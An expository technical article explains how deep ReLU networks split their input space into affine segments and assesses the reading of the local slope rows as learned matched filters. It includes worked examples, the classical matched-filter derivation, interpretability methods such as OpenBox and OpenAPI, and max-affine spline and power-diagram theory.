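# Reading a deep ReLU network as a piecewise-affine partition of its input space, and what this says about learned matched filters

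## What is a piecewise-affine network, and what is a matched filter?

A deep neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a vector of learned constants (the biases) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every number in the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(u, 0), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. Around almost any input x, a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU acts as an affine map, Ax + b, meaning a linear map plus a constant. The map differs from one part of the input space to another, but within each part A and b are fixed and can be computed exactly.

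Each row of A is a list of weights, one per input value. The network multiplies each input value by its weight and adds the results. Engineers in radar and communications have long used the same operation to find a known signal in noise, and they call the best list of weights for this a matched filter. Several researchers have therefore proposed reading the rows of A as learned matched filters.

### ReLU layers

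A single ReLU unit computes max(w·x + b, 0), where x is the input, w the unit's weights and b its bias. The equation w·x + b = 0 defines a hyperplane, which is a point if the input has one dimension, a line if it has two and a plane if it has three. It is perpendicular to w and lies at distance |b|/‖w‖ from the origin. *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) describes the unit as having two modes, with zero output on one side of the hyperplane and linear output with gradient w on the other.

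With one input variable the hyperplane is a hinge, a point where the slope changes. Three units with hinges at 0, 1 and 2 can give

f(x) = max(x, 0) − 2·max(x − 1, 0) + 2·max(x − 2, 0).

| Inputs | Units that are on | f(x) | Slope | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | first | x | 1 | 0 |
| 1 < x ≤ 2 | first and second | 2 − x | −1 | 2 |
| x > 2 | all three | x − 2 | 1 | −2 |

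The graph is flat, rises to 1, falls back to 0 and rises again. Neighbouring pieces agree at the hinges because each of the three terms is continuous. At x = 1, for example, both x and 2 − x equal 1. The offsets come from the biases of the units that are on, multiplied by the weights that follow them. In the third row, for instance, the second unit has bias −1 and output weight −2, which gives the offset 2.

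Feeding f into one more ReLU unit gives g(x) = max(f(x) − ½, 0). This single second-layer unit switches at three points, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, where f crosses ½. For higher dimensions, *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes how a later unit's hyperplane, drawn in the original input space, bends each time it crosses a hyperplane from an earlier layer.

For any given input, some ReLU units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, each ReLU just multiplies its input by one or zero, so the whole network is a chain of affine maps, which is itself affine. The function as a whole is continuous because every layer is. The same argument works for any continuous activation made of straight pieces, such as the absolute value. Balestriero and colleagues note that their analysis does not fully cover transformers, although transformers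 contain networks of this type as building blocks.

*Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) proved the converse, that ReLU networks can compute every continuous piecewise linear function from n numbers to one. For n = 1, a single hidden layer is enough. We therefore learn almost nothing about a trained network from the fact that it is piecewise affine, and have to look at which pieces the training produced to find anything of interest.

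### Segments, slopes and offsets

The *activation pattern* of an input is the list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. A *segment*, also called a linear region, tile or polytope, is a set of inputs on which the network applies one affine map. In the segment containing x, the network multiplies the input by the *slope matrix* A[x] and adds a constant *offset* b[x]. A *learned matched filter*, or *filter*, is one row of A[x]. Its inner product with the input, plus the matching entry of b[x], gives one output.

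*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives a small example network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, one output and no biases. For an input with x₂ > x₁ > 0, the first layer passes on x₁ and x₂, and the second passes on x₂ − x₁ and x₂. The third unit is off in both layers. The output layer subtracts x₂ from x₂ − x₁ and gets −x₁, so the filter on this segment is (−1, 0) and the offset is 0. The input x₂ helps decide which segment applies and passes through both layers, but its two contributions cancel at the output, which can't be seen from the weights of any one layer.

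The word "segment" is ambiguous, as the function g above shows. Its four units have seven activation patterns, out of a conceivable sixteen. But g is zero both for x < 0 and for 0 < x < 0.5, under two different patterns, and the pattern also changes at x = 2 without changing the affine function. Merging such neighbours leaves five intervals but only four different affine functions, since g is zero on two separate intervals. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in the literature, and traced several small errors in published work to confusion between them.

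Defining one segment per activation pattern is the practical choice for reading filters, because the pattern fixes both A[x] and b[x]. As Hanin and Rolnick (2019) point out in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, these segments are also convex, while regions defined by the function alone need not be. The drawback is that two neighbouring segments may have the same map, for example when a whole layer is off. Hanin and Rolnick proved that for generic weights most activation patterns have their own gradient, so counting by pattern and counting by function usually give similar numbers.

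### The classical matched filter

A radar receiver must detect whether a noisy recording contains an echo of a known transmitted pulse. The recorded numbers x equal n if there is no echo and s + n if there is one, where s is the known signal and n is noise with mean zero. A linear detector computes f·x, where f is a chosen list of weights, and reports a detection when the result exceeds a threshold.

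If the noise is white, meaning that its values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best weights are the values of the signal s, so the filter multiplies the recording by s, value by value, and sums the products. When the noise is also Gaussian, this rule gives the highest chance of detection for any chosen rate of false alarms. *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks* (2021) presents this result and notes that the guarantee covers only one known signal, and that the simplest extension to a family of signals is no longer optimal.

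Real noise is often correlated ("coloured"): a disturbance that raises one value tends to raise its neighbours. Let C be the covariance matrix of the noise. The signal then contributes f·s to the detector's output, and the noise contributes a random term with variance fᵀCf. Vio and Andreani (2021), in *Everything you always wanted to know about matched filters*, derive the best weights by holding the signal's contribution fixed and making the noise variance as small as possible. With f·s held at 1 and a Lagrange multiplier λ, the quantity to minimise is

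fᵀCf − λ(f·s − 1).

Setting its derivative to zero gives 2Cf = λs, so f is proportional to C⁻¹s. The scale of f does not matter, because it multiplies signal and noise alike. With this f, the signal-to-noise ratio, (f·s)²/(fᵀCf), reaches its maximum, sᵀC⁻¹s. For white noise, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, so f is proportional to s. Radar engineers still start from the general formula. For example, *Rapid Adaptive Matched Filter for Detecting Radar Targets with Unknown Velocity* (2026) takes weights proportional to C⁻¹s as the optimum detector, where C is the covariance of radar clutter plus thermal noise.

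The best filter can differ greatly from the signal, even when the input has only two numbers. Let the signal be s = (2, 1), and let the noise in each number have variance 1, with correlation 0.8 between the two. Then C⁻¹s is proportional to (2, −1), so the best filter gives the second number a negative weight even though the signal raises it.

| Weights f | Signal f·s | Noise variance fᵀCf | Signal-to-noise ratio |
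|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the signal itself | 5 | 8.2 | 3.05 |
| (2, 0), first number only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, −1), the matched filter | 3 | 1.8 | 5 |

Subtracting the second number reduces the signal by one unit but removes more than half of the noise variance, because the two numbers share most of their noise. Correlating with the signal itself does worse here than ignoring the second number.

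Correlated noise does not always have this effect. With the same C and a signal of (1, 1), the best filter is also (1, 1). *Weak-value amplification and optimal parameter estimation in the presence of correlated noise* (2017) analyzes the related problem of combining two measurements of one quantity. Equal weights are best when the variances are equal and the correlation is positive. But if the noise in the first measurement is always exactly twice the noise in the second, then twice the second measurement minus the first gives the quantity with no noise.

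### Detecting a signal and regressing a quantity

A detector answers yes or no. A regression returns a number, such as the distance to a target or the relaxation time of a tissue. Both can use a weighted sum of the input, and people call the weights a filter in both cases. (Vio and Andreani remark that C⁻¹s is strictly speaking not even a filter, since engineers reserve that word for convolutions and this is a correlation.)

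Detection and estimation sometimes use the same weights. Suppose the signal has a known shape g and an unknown strength a, so that x = ag + n. The least-squares estimate of a is x·C⁻¹g divided by g·C⁻¹g, which is the matched filter's output, rescaled. Vio and Andreani show that testing whether this estimate is significantly above zero is the same test as matched-filter detection.

The weights differ when the unknown quantity changes the shape of the signal and not just its strength. Let μ(θ) be the mean signal when the quantity has the value θ, and μ′ its rate of change. An estimator that works near a given θ has to respond to changes in θ, so the constraint becomes f·μ′ = 1, and the minimisation above now gives weights proportional to C⁻¹μ′. *The sign rule and beyond* (2013), a study of how groups of neurons encode a stimulus, uses the corresponding measure of accuracy, μ′ᵀC⁻¹μ′, whose inverse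 is the smallest error variance that a local linear unbiased estimator can reach. The mean signal enters this formula only through its rate of change.

In a variation of the same example, the first number always has mean 2 and the second has an unknown mean θ. At θ = 1, the mean signal is (2, 1), as before, and the noise is the same. The best estimate of θ is −0.8x₁ + x₂ + 1.6, which has error variance 0.36, compared with 1 for using x₂ alone. So on the same data, the detector's weights are (2, −1) and the regression's are (−0.8, 1), with opposite signs in both positions. The regression also needs the constant 1.6, because without it the estimates would be too low by 1.6 on average.

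This estimate has the form of a slope row plus an offset. If μ(θ) follows a curve, μ′ and the best weights change along it, so no single row is best over the whole range. A piecewise-affine network can apply a different row and offset in each segment.

### How the two ideas came together

Researchers first studied linear pieces to try to explain why depth helps. Pascanu and colleagues, and then Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, counted the linear pieces that deep and shallow networks can produce with the same number of units, and used the count as a measure of flexibility. Montúfar and colleagues also noticed that one can start from an example, track which linear piece each layer uses, and so recover the weights that connect the input to any hidden unit. They called the pictures of these weights a byproduct of the theory.

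Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) introduced the matched-filter reading in *Mad Max*, an expanded version of a conference paper from the same year. They described the layers as max-affine spline operators, maps whose every output is the maximum of several affine functions. For a network that classifies inputs, they read each row of the end-to-end matrix A[x] as the matched filter of one class. The largest output determines the class, and the offset can reflect that some classes are more common than others. In support, they cite the optimality of a bank of matched filters in white Gaussian noise. That result concerns fixed filters for known signals, whereas the rows of A[x] change with the input and are learned by training on a loss function. Although the inner products between these rows and the input are exact, calling the rows matched filters is an interpretation that needs separate evidence.

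In *Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified*, Stanković and Mandic (2021) use "matched filter" to describe the convolution inside a network, which is used to detect a feature in its input. After training, a convolution kernel is the same for every input, whereas a row of A[x] combines all the layers and holds only within its segment.

Golbabaee, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Geometry of Deep Learning for Magnetic Resonance Fingerprinting*, later applied the spline description to medical imaging. In magnetic resonance fingerprinting, a scanner applies a varying sequence of pulses, and each tissue produces a characteristic series of signals, its fingerprint. The original method already used matched filters in the classical sense. A computer compares the series measured at each point of the image with a simulated dictionary of fingerprints and takes the best match (Davies, Puy and colleagues,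 2013, *A Compressed Sensing Framework for Magnetic Resonance Fingerprinting*). Golbabaee and colleagues trained a small network to return two tissue properties, the relaxation times T1 and T2, without the dictionary search. They also called the two rows of A[x] matched filters, but warned against confusing them with dictionary matching, because these rows regress T1 and T2 directly.

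## How are the segment and the filters of one input computed?

Running a network once on an input x shows its activation pattern. Multiplying out the layers with that pattern fixed gives the filters and the offset.

### The formula

Suppose that layer l multiplies its input by a matrix Wₗ and adds biases cₗ, with a ReLU after every layer except the last. Let Dₗ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer l that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For this input, applying the ReLU is the same as multiplying by Dₗ. With three layers, the output is

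z(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + c₁) + c₂) + c₃.

Separating the terms that contain x from those that do not gives

A[x] = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

b[x] = c₃ + W₃D₂c₂ + W₃D₂W₂D₁c₁.

Deeper networks have longer products of the same form. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for any activation with two slopes. For the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of zero, that number replaces the 0 in the mask Dₗ.

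*The Self-Simplifying Machine* (Knauth, 2020) explains that switching a unit off with a mask has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. If every unit in a layer is off, A[x] is zero and the output is constant throughout the segment.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that the offset is the sum of each bias multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. A ReLU network without biases therefore has no offset.

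### A network worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

u = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ + 1)

z = 2u − 1

At the input (2, 1), the numbers entering the three ReLUs (their pre-activations) are 2, 1 and 1. All three units are on, and z = 1. The first-layer weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the later layers multiply them by 1 and −2, then by 2. The filter is therefore

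2·[(1, 1) − 2·(1, −1)] = (−2, 6).

The biases of h₁, h₂, u and z are −1, 0, 1 and −1. They reach the output multiplied by 2, −4, 2 and 1, so the offset is −2 + 0 + 2 − 1 = −1. As a check, −2·2 + 6·1 − 1 = 1.

At (1, 2), the pre-activation of h₂ is −1, so this unit is off and its term is zero. The filter is 2·(1, 1) = (2, 2), the offset is again −1, and z = 5.

The same pre-activations determine the segment. The pattern at (2, 1) holds wherever all three are positive. The first two conditions are x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂. Substituting h₁ and h₂ into the pre-activation of u gives −x₁ + 3x₂, so the third condition is x₁ < 3x₂. The segment is a wedge between the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = 3x₂, with its tip cut off by x₁ + x₂ = 1.

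Repeating this for the other patterns gives the whole partition.

| h₁, h₂, u | Segment | Filter | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₂ < x₁ < 3x₂ | (−2, 6) | −1 |
| on, off, on | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | (2, 2) | −1 |
| on, on, off | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≥ 3x₂ | (0, 0) | −1 |
| off, on, on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and 0 < x₁ − x₂ < ½ | (−4, 4) | 1 |
| off, on, off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ ½ | (0, 0) | −1 |
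| off, off, on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | (0, 0) | 1 |

Only six of the eight conceivable patterns occur. When h₂ is off, the pre-activation of u is h₁ + 1, which is at least 1, so u must be on.

The first two segments meet on the line x₁ = x₂. At a point (t, t) on this border, the first map gives −2t + 6t − 1 and the second gives 2t + 2t − 1. Both equal 4t − 1, so the output is continuous. The filter, however, jumps by

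(−2, 6) − (2, 2) = (−4, 4) = −4·(1, −1),

and (1, −1) is the normal of the border, the direction perpendicular to it. This happens wherever a single unit switches. The two maps agree everywhere on the border, so their filters must respond equally to any movement along it and can differ only along the normal. The factor −4 is the weight with which h₂ reaches the output.

The jump reverses the sign of the weight on x₁, from 2 to −2. The inputs (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) are almost identical and have almost the same output, yet raising x₁ increases the output at the first and lowers it at the second. The sign of a filter weight at one input may therefore not hold at nearby inputs.

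### Other kinds of layers

A convolution is also a matrix multiplication, with the same few kernel weights repeated at every position in the image, so its matrix takes the place of Wₗ. Average-pooling, which replaces each block of values with its mean, is also multiplication by a fixed matrix.

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each block. For a given input, this is the same as multiplying by a matrix with a single 1 in each row, at the position of the largest value. Since that position depends on the input, the activation pattern has to include it, and the segment gains extra borders. According to *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), candidate i is kept over candidate j as long as (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (bᵢ − bⱼ) ≥ 0, where wᵢ and wⱼ are their slopes and bᵢ and bⱼ their offsets.

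Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and variance. During training, it usually does this using the current batch's statistics, so the output for one input depends on the others in the batch. At inference, the mean μ and standard deviation σ are stored constants. The layer then applies the affine map v ↦ γ(v − μ)/σ + β, where γ and β are learned. Its constant part, β − γμ/σ, contributes to b[x]. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that such implicit biases are often much larger than a network's explicit ones.

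A skip connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output, sometimes after multiplying it by a matrix Sₗ. The factor DₗWₗ in the product becomes DₗWₗ + Sₗ. Balestriero and Baraniuk expand this product into one term for each route through the network, which describes a residual network as a sum of convolutional networks of different depths with shared weights. The sign conditions are found the same way as without skip connections, and *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) also turns the state of each first-layer unit into one linear inequality.

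### The practical algorithm

Nobody needs to build these matrices explicitly, since ordinary deep-learning software can already differentiate a network.

1. Switch the network to inference mode and run x through it, keeping the output z(x).
2. For each output, run one backward pass to the input. The gradient is the matching row of A[x].
3. Compute b[x] = z(x) − A[x]x.

The backward pass works because the chain rule multiplies the same weights and masks, starting from the output. A classifier with ten classes needs ten backward passes, one per class. Each must start from a value before the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities. The softmax is not piecewise affine, so the gradient of a probability varies even within a segment.

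Step 3 guarantees that the formula holds at x, so testing it there proves nothing. A useful test is to compare A[x]x′ + b[x] with the network's output z(x′) for another input x′ that has the same activation pattern as x.

If x lies exactly on a border, the gradient is not defined. Duan and colleagues suggest choosing the shortest vector among the weighted averages of the neighbouring gradients. At (1, 1) in the worked network, this would give (2, 2). Inputs on a border have probability zero under any smooth distribution, though rounding can produce them.

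### How far the filters hold

The inequalities in the worked example generalise. Let p be a unit's pre-activation at x, and let g be its gradient with respect to the input. At another point x′ in the segment, the pre-activation is p + g·(x′ − x). This value must be at least zero if the unit is on and at most zero if it is off. Each unit contributes one such inequality, and together they bound a convex region.

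Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, use this form to calculate how far x is from the edge of its segment. The distance to a unit's hyperplane is |p|/‖g‖, and the filters are certain to hold within a radius equal to the smallest of these distances. At (2, 1), the distances for h₁, h₂ and u are 1.41, 0.71 and 0.32, so the filter (−2, 6) is exact within a radius of 0.32.

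The calculation needs the gradient of every hidden unit, which would take many backward passes. Lee and colleagues avoid these by freezing the activation pattern, which makes the network a single affine map, and running the zero vector and each unit vector through it. In the worked example, the frozen network gives −1 for (0, 0), −3 for (1, 0) and 5 for (0, 1). Subtracting the first result from the other two gives the filter (−2, 6). The same passes also give the gradients of all the hidden units. With d input values, this takes d + 1 forward passes, which can run in parallel. For training with a penalty on these gradients, the method was about 12 times faster than backward passes.

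The radii can be tiny. Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer network to 98% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The median radius around a test image was 0.0006, and each of the 10,000 test images had a different local map. Adding a term to the training loss that pushes borders away from the data raised the median to 0.0092 at the same accuracy. Max-pooling adds borders, which complicates the calculation, so Lee and colleagues recommend average-pooling or convolutions with larger steps instead.

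### OpenBox

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, used the closed form to explain classifiers. They wanted explanations that match the network's behaviour exactly and are similar for similar inputs. Their method, OpenBox, runs every training example through the network and records its activation pattern. For each new pattern, it computes the segment's affine map and inequalities, which gives a list of linear classifiers, each with the region where it applies.

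The main tests used small greyscale images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. One task was to tell ankle boots from bags, and the other was to tell coats from pullovers. Each task had 8,000 training images. The networks had ten hidden units, which allow 1,024 possible patterns. OpenBox found 78 patterns for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers.

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input. LIME was too slow for the full test sets, so they sampled 600 images per task. OpenBox reproduced the network's probabilities on every image. LIME's predicted probabilities were slightly off for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox's exact match follows from the algebra, so the comparison measures only LIME's error.

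The consistency test compared the weights for each image with those for its nearest neighbour. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave the image and its neighbour identical weights, while LIME's weights were clearly less similar. The size of the networks probably explains much of this result. In the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, no two test images shared a local map, so the guarantee of one explanation per segment would not have helped there.

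Some filters were also easier to read than others. Those for boots and bags highlighted recognisable parts such as the ankle and heel, but those for coats and pullovers were cluttered. Retraining the network with non-negative and sparse weights produced filters that showed the collar and breast of coats and the shoulders of pullovers, and test accuracy barely changed (86.7%, against 86.8% before). OpenBox computes the filters exactly for both networks, so the improvement came from training a different network.

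In the retrained network for coats and pullovers, a single segment contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images. Most of the network's advantage over logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same images, seems to have come from finding a better linear classifier, and little of it from dividing up the inputs. The large segment's linear classifier was right on 89.4% of its images, so it would be right on at least 88% of all 8,000 even if it failed on the other 126. Logistic regression reached 84.7%. Chu and colleagues instead interpret the result as "divide and conquer", in which the network sets aside a few awkward images so that one linear classifier can separate the rest.

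### Recovering the map through an API

OpenBox needs the network's weights, but companies often keep these secret and offer only an API, an online interface that returns predictions. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019) showed that class probabilities are enough to recover the part of the local map that separates the classes.

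Within a segment, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is an affine function of the input. Its slope is the difference between the two classes' filters. For an input of d numbers, the function has d + 1 unknowns, which are the d components of the slope and a constant. If d + 1 queries all fell in one segment, solving the resulting linear equations would give these unknowns, but the user can't see where the segment ends.

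The OpenAPI method therefore makes one extra query. It draws random points from a small cube around the input and checks whether all d + 2 equations have a common solution. If they do, the solution is correct with probability 1. If they don't, some points lay outside the segment, and the method halves the cube and tries again. It can find only the differences between filters, because adding the same affine function to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

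Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on networks with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units, using all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It needed an average of 10.8 rounds on MNIST and 10.3 on Fashion-MNIST. Each round takes 785 new queries, so explaining one image took more than 8,000 on average. OpenAPI had the smallest errors in these tests. Methods with a fixed sampling distance did worse because large distances crossed borders and very small ones caused rounding errors, especially when the network gave one class a probability close to 1. OpenAPI's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding would affect it too if the cube became small enough.

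Model extraction attacks, which try to copy a whole network from its outputs, use the same products of weights and masks. Examples are *Navigating the Deep* (2025) and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), which covers attacks that see only the predicted label.

### Explanations from the inequalities

The methods so far explain an output by its filter. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use the borders of the segment instead. Their method is intended for networks that control autonomous systems, where a user may ask why the network chose one action or why it did not choose another.

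To answer a "why" question, their algorithm lists the inequalities of the segment and adds those that make the chosen output the largest. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to remove every inequality that the others imply.

Suppose the worked network outputs "yes" when z is positive and "no" otherwise. At (2, 1) it outputs "yes", and the explanation is x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ and 3x₂ − x₁ > ½. These conditions guarantee a "yes", but x₁ > x₂ is listed only because the segment ends there. Every input with x₁ ≤ x₂ also gets a "yes". The list is a minimal description of part of one segment, but it may include conditions that don't affect the decision.

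For a "why not" question, the algorithm first checks whether the other answer occurs anywhere in the same segment. If it does, the explanation is the inequality that separates the two answers. If not, the algorithm switches units one at a time, then two at a time and so on, until it finds a segment where the other answer occurs, and reports the inequalities of the switched units. For example, the answer "no" does not occur in the segment of (1, 2). Switching h₂ on leads to the segment of (2, 1), where "no" does occur, so the explanation for "why not no?" is x₁ ≤ x₂. This is a good explanation here because no input that satisfies it gets the answer "no", but it omits that switching h₂ also moves the border of u from x₁ + x₂ = 0 to x₁ = 3x₂.

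A "why" explanation requires solving about one linear program per unit. The search for a "why not" explanation can go through all 2ⁿ patterns of n units in the worst case, though Woods and colleagues expect it to stop much earlier. A bigger problem may be that each inequality can involve every input value, so for an image of 784 pixels a single condition may involve a weighted sum of 784 numbers. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are "arguably not very satisfying" and suggest sparser networks or fewer inputs. They published an implementation but no experiments, and have not yet tested the explanations on users.

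## What does spline theory prove about the decomposition?

*A Spline Theory of Deep Learning* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) connects ReLU networks with splines, which are functions assembled from simple pieces. The theory describes how the weights determine these pieces and when the filter in use gives the largest output of all available filters. Computing a filter doesn't require the theory.

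### Affine and max-affine splines

An affine spline consists of a partition of the input space and one affine function for each part. In general, one has to specify both, because the functions alone do not determine which applies where. For example, the three-hinge function f has the pieces 0, x, 2 − x and x − 2. At x = 1.5, the third piece applies and gives 0.5, whereas the second would give 1.5.

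Fitting such a spline to data therefore means finding the pieces and their borders together. According to the survey by Balestriero and colleagues, this is a hard combinatorial problem even for one input variable if the borders can move freely, and it is unclear how to extend the method to two variables.

A max-affine spline needs no separate partition. It is the largest of several affine functions,

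s(x) = maxᵣ (aᵣ·x + bᵣ),

with slopes aᵣ and offsets bᵣ. Piece r applies wherever it is the largest, so the border between pieces r and q lies on the hyperplane (aᵣ − a_q)·x + bᵣ − b_q = 0. For instance, max(0, x, 2x − 1) has borders at 0 and 1. Lowering the middle offset from 0 to −1 gives max(0, x − 1, 2x − 1). The middle piece is now never the largest, and a single border remains at ½. Changing one number has moved the borders and removed a segment.

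A max-affine spline can only represent a convex function, one whose graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. Conversely, every continuous convex function with finitely many affine pieces is a max-affine spline, because each piece, extended over the whole space, stays at or below the function.

### From layers to networks

A max-affine spline operator, or MASO, is a list of max-affine splines, one for each output. A ReLU layer is a MASO because each unit computes the larger of two affine functions, 0 and w·x + b. Max-pooling over a block of four values is also a MASO because it takes the largest of four affine functions, each returning one of the values. Convolutions and average-pooling are MASOs with a single piece.

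A network built from these layers is a composition of MASOs. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that the composition is an affine spline operator, meaning that each output is an affine spline, but in general it is not a MASO. Each output of a MASO is convex, and the output of the network worked by hand above is not. It is 5 at (1, 2) and 1 at (2, 1), so a convex function with these values could be at most 3 at the midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), but the network's output there is 5. Convexity fails because h₂ enters u with weight −2, and multiplying a convex function by a negative number makes it concave.

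If all weights after the first layer are non-negative, this can't happen. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function. ReLU and max-pooling preserve convexity because they are convex and never decrease when their inputs grow. Each output is then convex in the network's input, and the whole network is a MASO. The first layer's weights and all the biases may have any sign.

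Changing the −2 in the worked network to +2, for example, gives

z = max(1, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, 4x₁ − 4x₂ + 1, 6x₁ − 2x₂ − 1).

Balestriero and Baraniuk present this kind of condition as necessary and sufficient, but it is not necessary. ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) has a negative weight but equals ReLU(x), which is convex.

Convexity severely restricts a single output but restricts a classifier less, because the predicted class depends on differences between class scores, and a difference of two convex functions need not be convex. For example, the function f is not convex, but it equals the convex function max(x, 0) + 2·max(x − 2, 0) minus the convex function 2·max(x − 1, 0).

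### Greedy selection of filters

Balestriero and Baraniuk call the rows of A[x] templates and describe the forward pass as "hierarchical, greedy template matching". The matching is greedy because each unit outputs the larger of its two pieces, regardless of the effect on later layers.

At the input (2, 1), the unit h₂ outputs max(0, x₁ − x₂) = 1. Because h₂ reaches the output with weight −4, taking the larger value lowers z. The table shows what z would be at (2, 1) if we fixed the states of h₁ and h₂ by hand and kept u on.

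| h₁, h₂ | z with the original weight −2 | z with the weight +2 |
|---|---|---|
| on, on (the actual states) | 1 | 9 |
| on, off | 5 | 5 |
| off, on | −3 | 5 |
| off, off | 1 | 1 |

The original network's forward pass uses the filter (−2, 6), which gives 1, even though (2, 2) would give 5. In the convex version, the forward pass gives the largest value in the column. This always happens when the later weights are non-negative, because raising any unit's output then cannot lower z. In that case, a single forward pass finds the largest value over up to 2ⁿ patterns of n units.

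Balestriero and Baraniuk call the greedy procedure sub-optimal in the general case, but "optimal" here means only that the output is as large as possible. An estimate of a relaxation time should be accurate rather than large, and a classifier gains nothing if the scores of the wrong classes also rise. Training also adjusts the weights with the greedy selection already in place. The result still weakens the analogy with a bank of matched filters, because a classical bank correlates the input with every filter and takes the strongest response, while a non-convex network may apply a filter that responds more weakly than others it could have formed.

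### Voronoi tilings and vector quantisation

Vector quantisation compresses data by replacing each input with the nearest of a fixed set of centres. The inputs nearest to each centre form a cell, and together the cells make up a Voronoi tiling. The link to max-affine splines comes from expanding a squared distance:

2(a·x + b) = ‖x‖² − [‖x − a‖² − (‖a‖² + 2b)].

Because ‖x‖² is the same for every piece, the largest piece is the one with the smallest value in square brackets. If every offset equals minus half the squared norm of its slope, then ‖a‖² + 2b is zero for every piece, and the piece whose slope is nearest to x applies. The partition is then a Voronoi tiling with the slopes as centres.

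The unit h₁ happens to meet this condition. One of its pieces has slope (0, 0) and offset 0, and the other has slope (1, 1) and offset −1. Its border, x₁ + x₂ = 1, runs halfway between the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The unit h₂ doesn't meet the condition, because its piece with slope (1, −1) would need offset −1 but has offset 0. Its border runs through (0, 0), which is one of its two centres.

Balestriero and Baraniuk compare the Voronoi case to K-means, a standard method for grouping data. Both use the same rule to assign an input to a centre. But K-means also moves each centre to the average of the data in its cell, so its centres look like typical inputs. The spline result does not require a slope to be such an average, and ordinary training does not impose the offsets that the Voronoi case requires.

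### Power diagrams

*The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to arbitrary offsets by using power diagrams. A power diagram assigns x to the centre μᵣ with the smallest value of ‖x − μᵣ‖² − ρᵣ. The number ρᵣ is called the radius, although it acts like a squared length. A larger radius enlarges the cell, and adding the same number to every radius leaves all the cells unchanged. For a single unit, the formula above gives μᵣ = aᵣ and ρᵣ = ‖aᵣ‖² + 2bᵣ.

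The sum of the unit outputs in a layer is itself a max-affine spline, because choosing the largest piece for every unit also maximises the sum. Each of its slopes is a sum of the units' slopes, and each of its offsets is a sum of their offsets. The centre of a segment, called its *centroid*, is the sum of the slopes that apply there. The segment's radius is the squared norm of the centroid plus twice the sum of the offsets. The first layer of the worked network has four centroids.

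| h₁, h₂ | Centroid μ | Radius ρ | ‖x − μ‖² − ρ at x = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| on, off | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| off, on | (1, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| on, on | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 |

The last row has the smallest value, and both units are indeed on at (2, 1).

A layer of K ReLU units can have up to 2ᴷ centroids, but finding the right one takes only K inner products, one per unit. Comparing the input with every centroid of an arbitrary power diagram of that size would soon become impossible as K grows. The layer avoids this because its centroids share weight vectors. All four centroids in the table come from two weight vectors, and changing the weights of h₂ moves two centroids at once, so training generally can't adjust one segment without changing others.

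### How later layers subdivide the segments

Within a first-layer segment, the input to the second layer is an affine function of x, so the second layer's units cut the segment along hyperplanes, forming another power diagram confined to that segment. Each later layer cuts the resulting pieces in the same way. Balestriero and colleagues call this a power diagram subdivision. In general, a deep network partitions its input space into nested power diagrams, each with its own centroids and radii.

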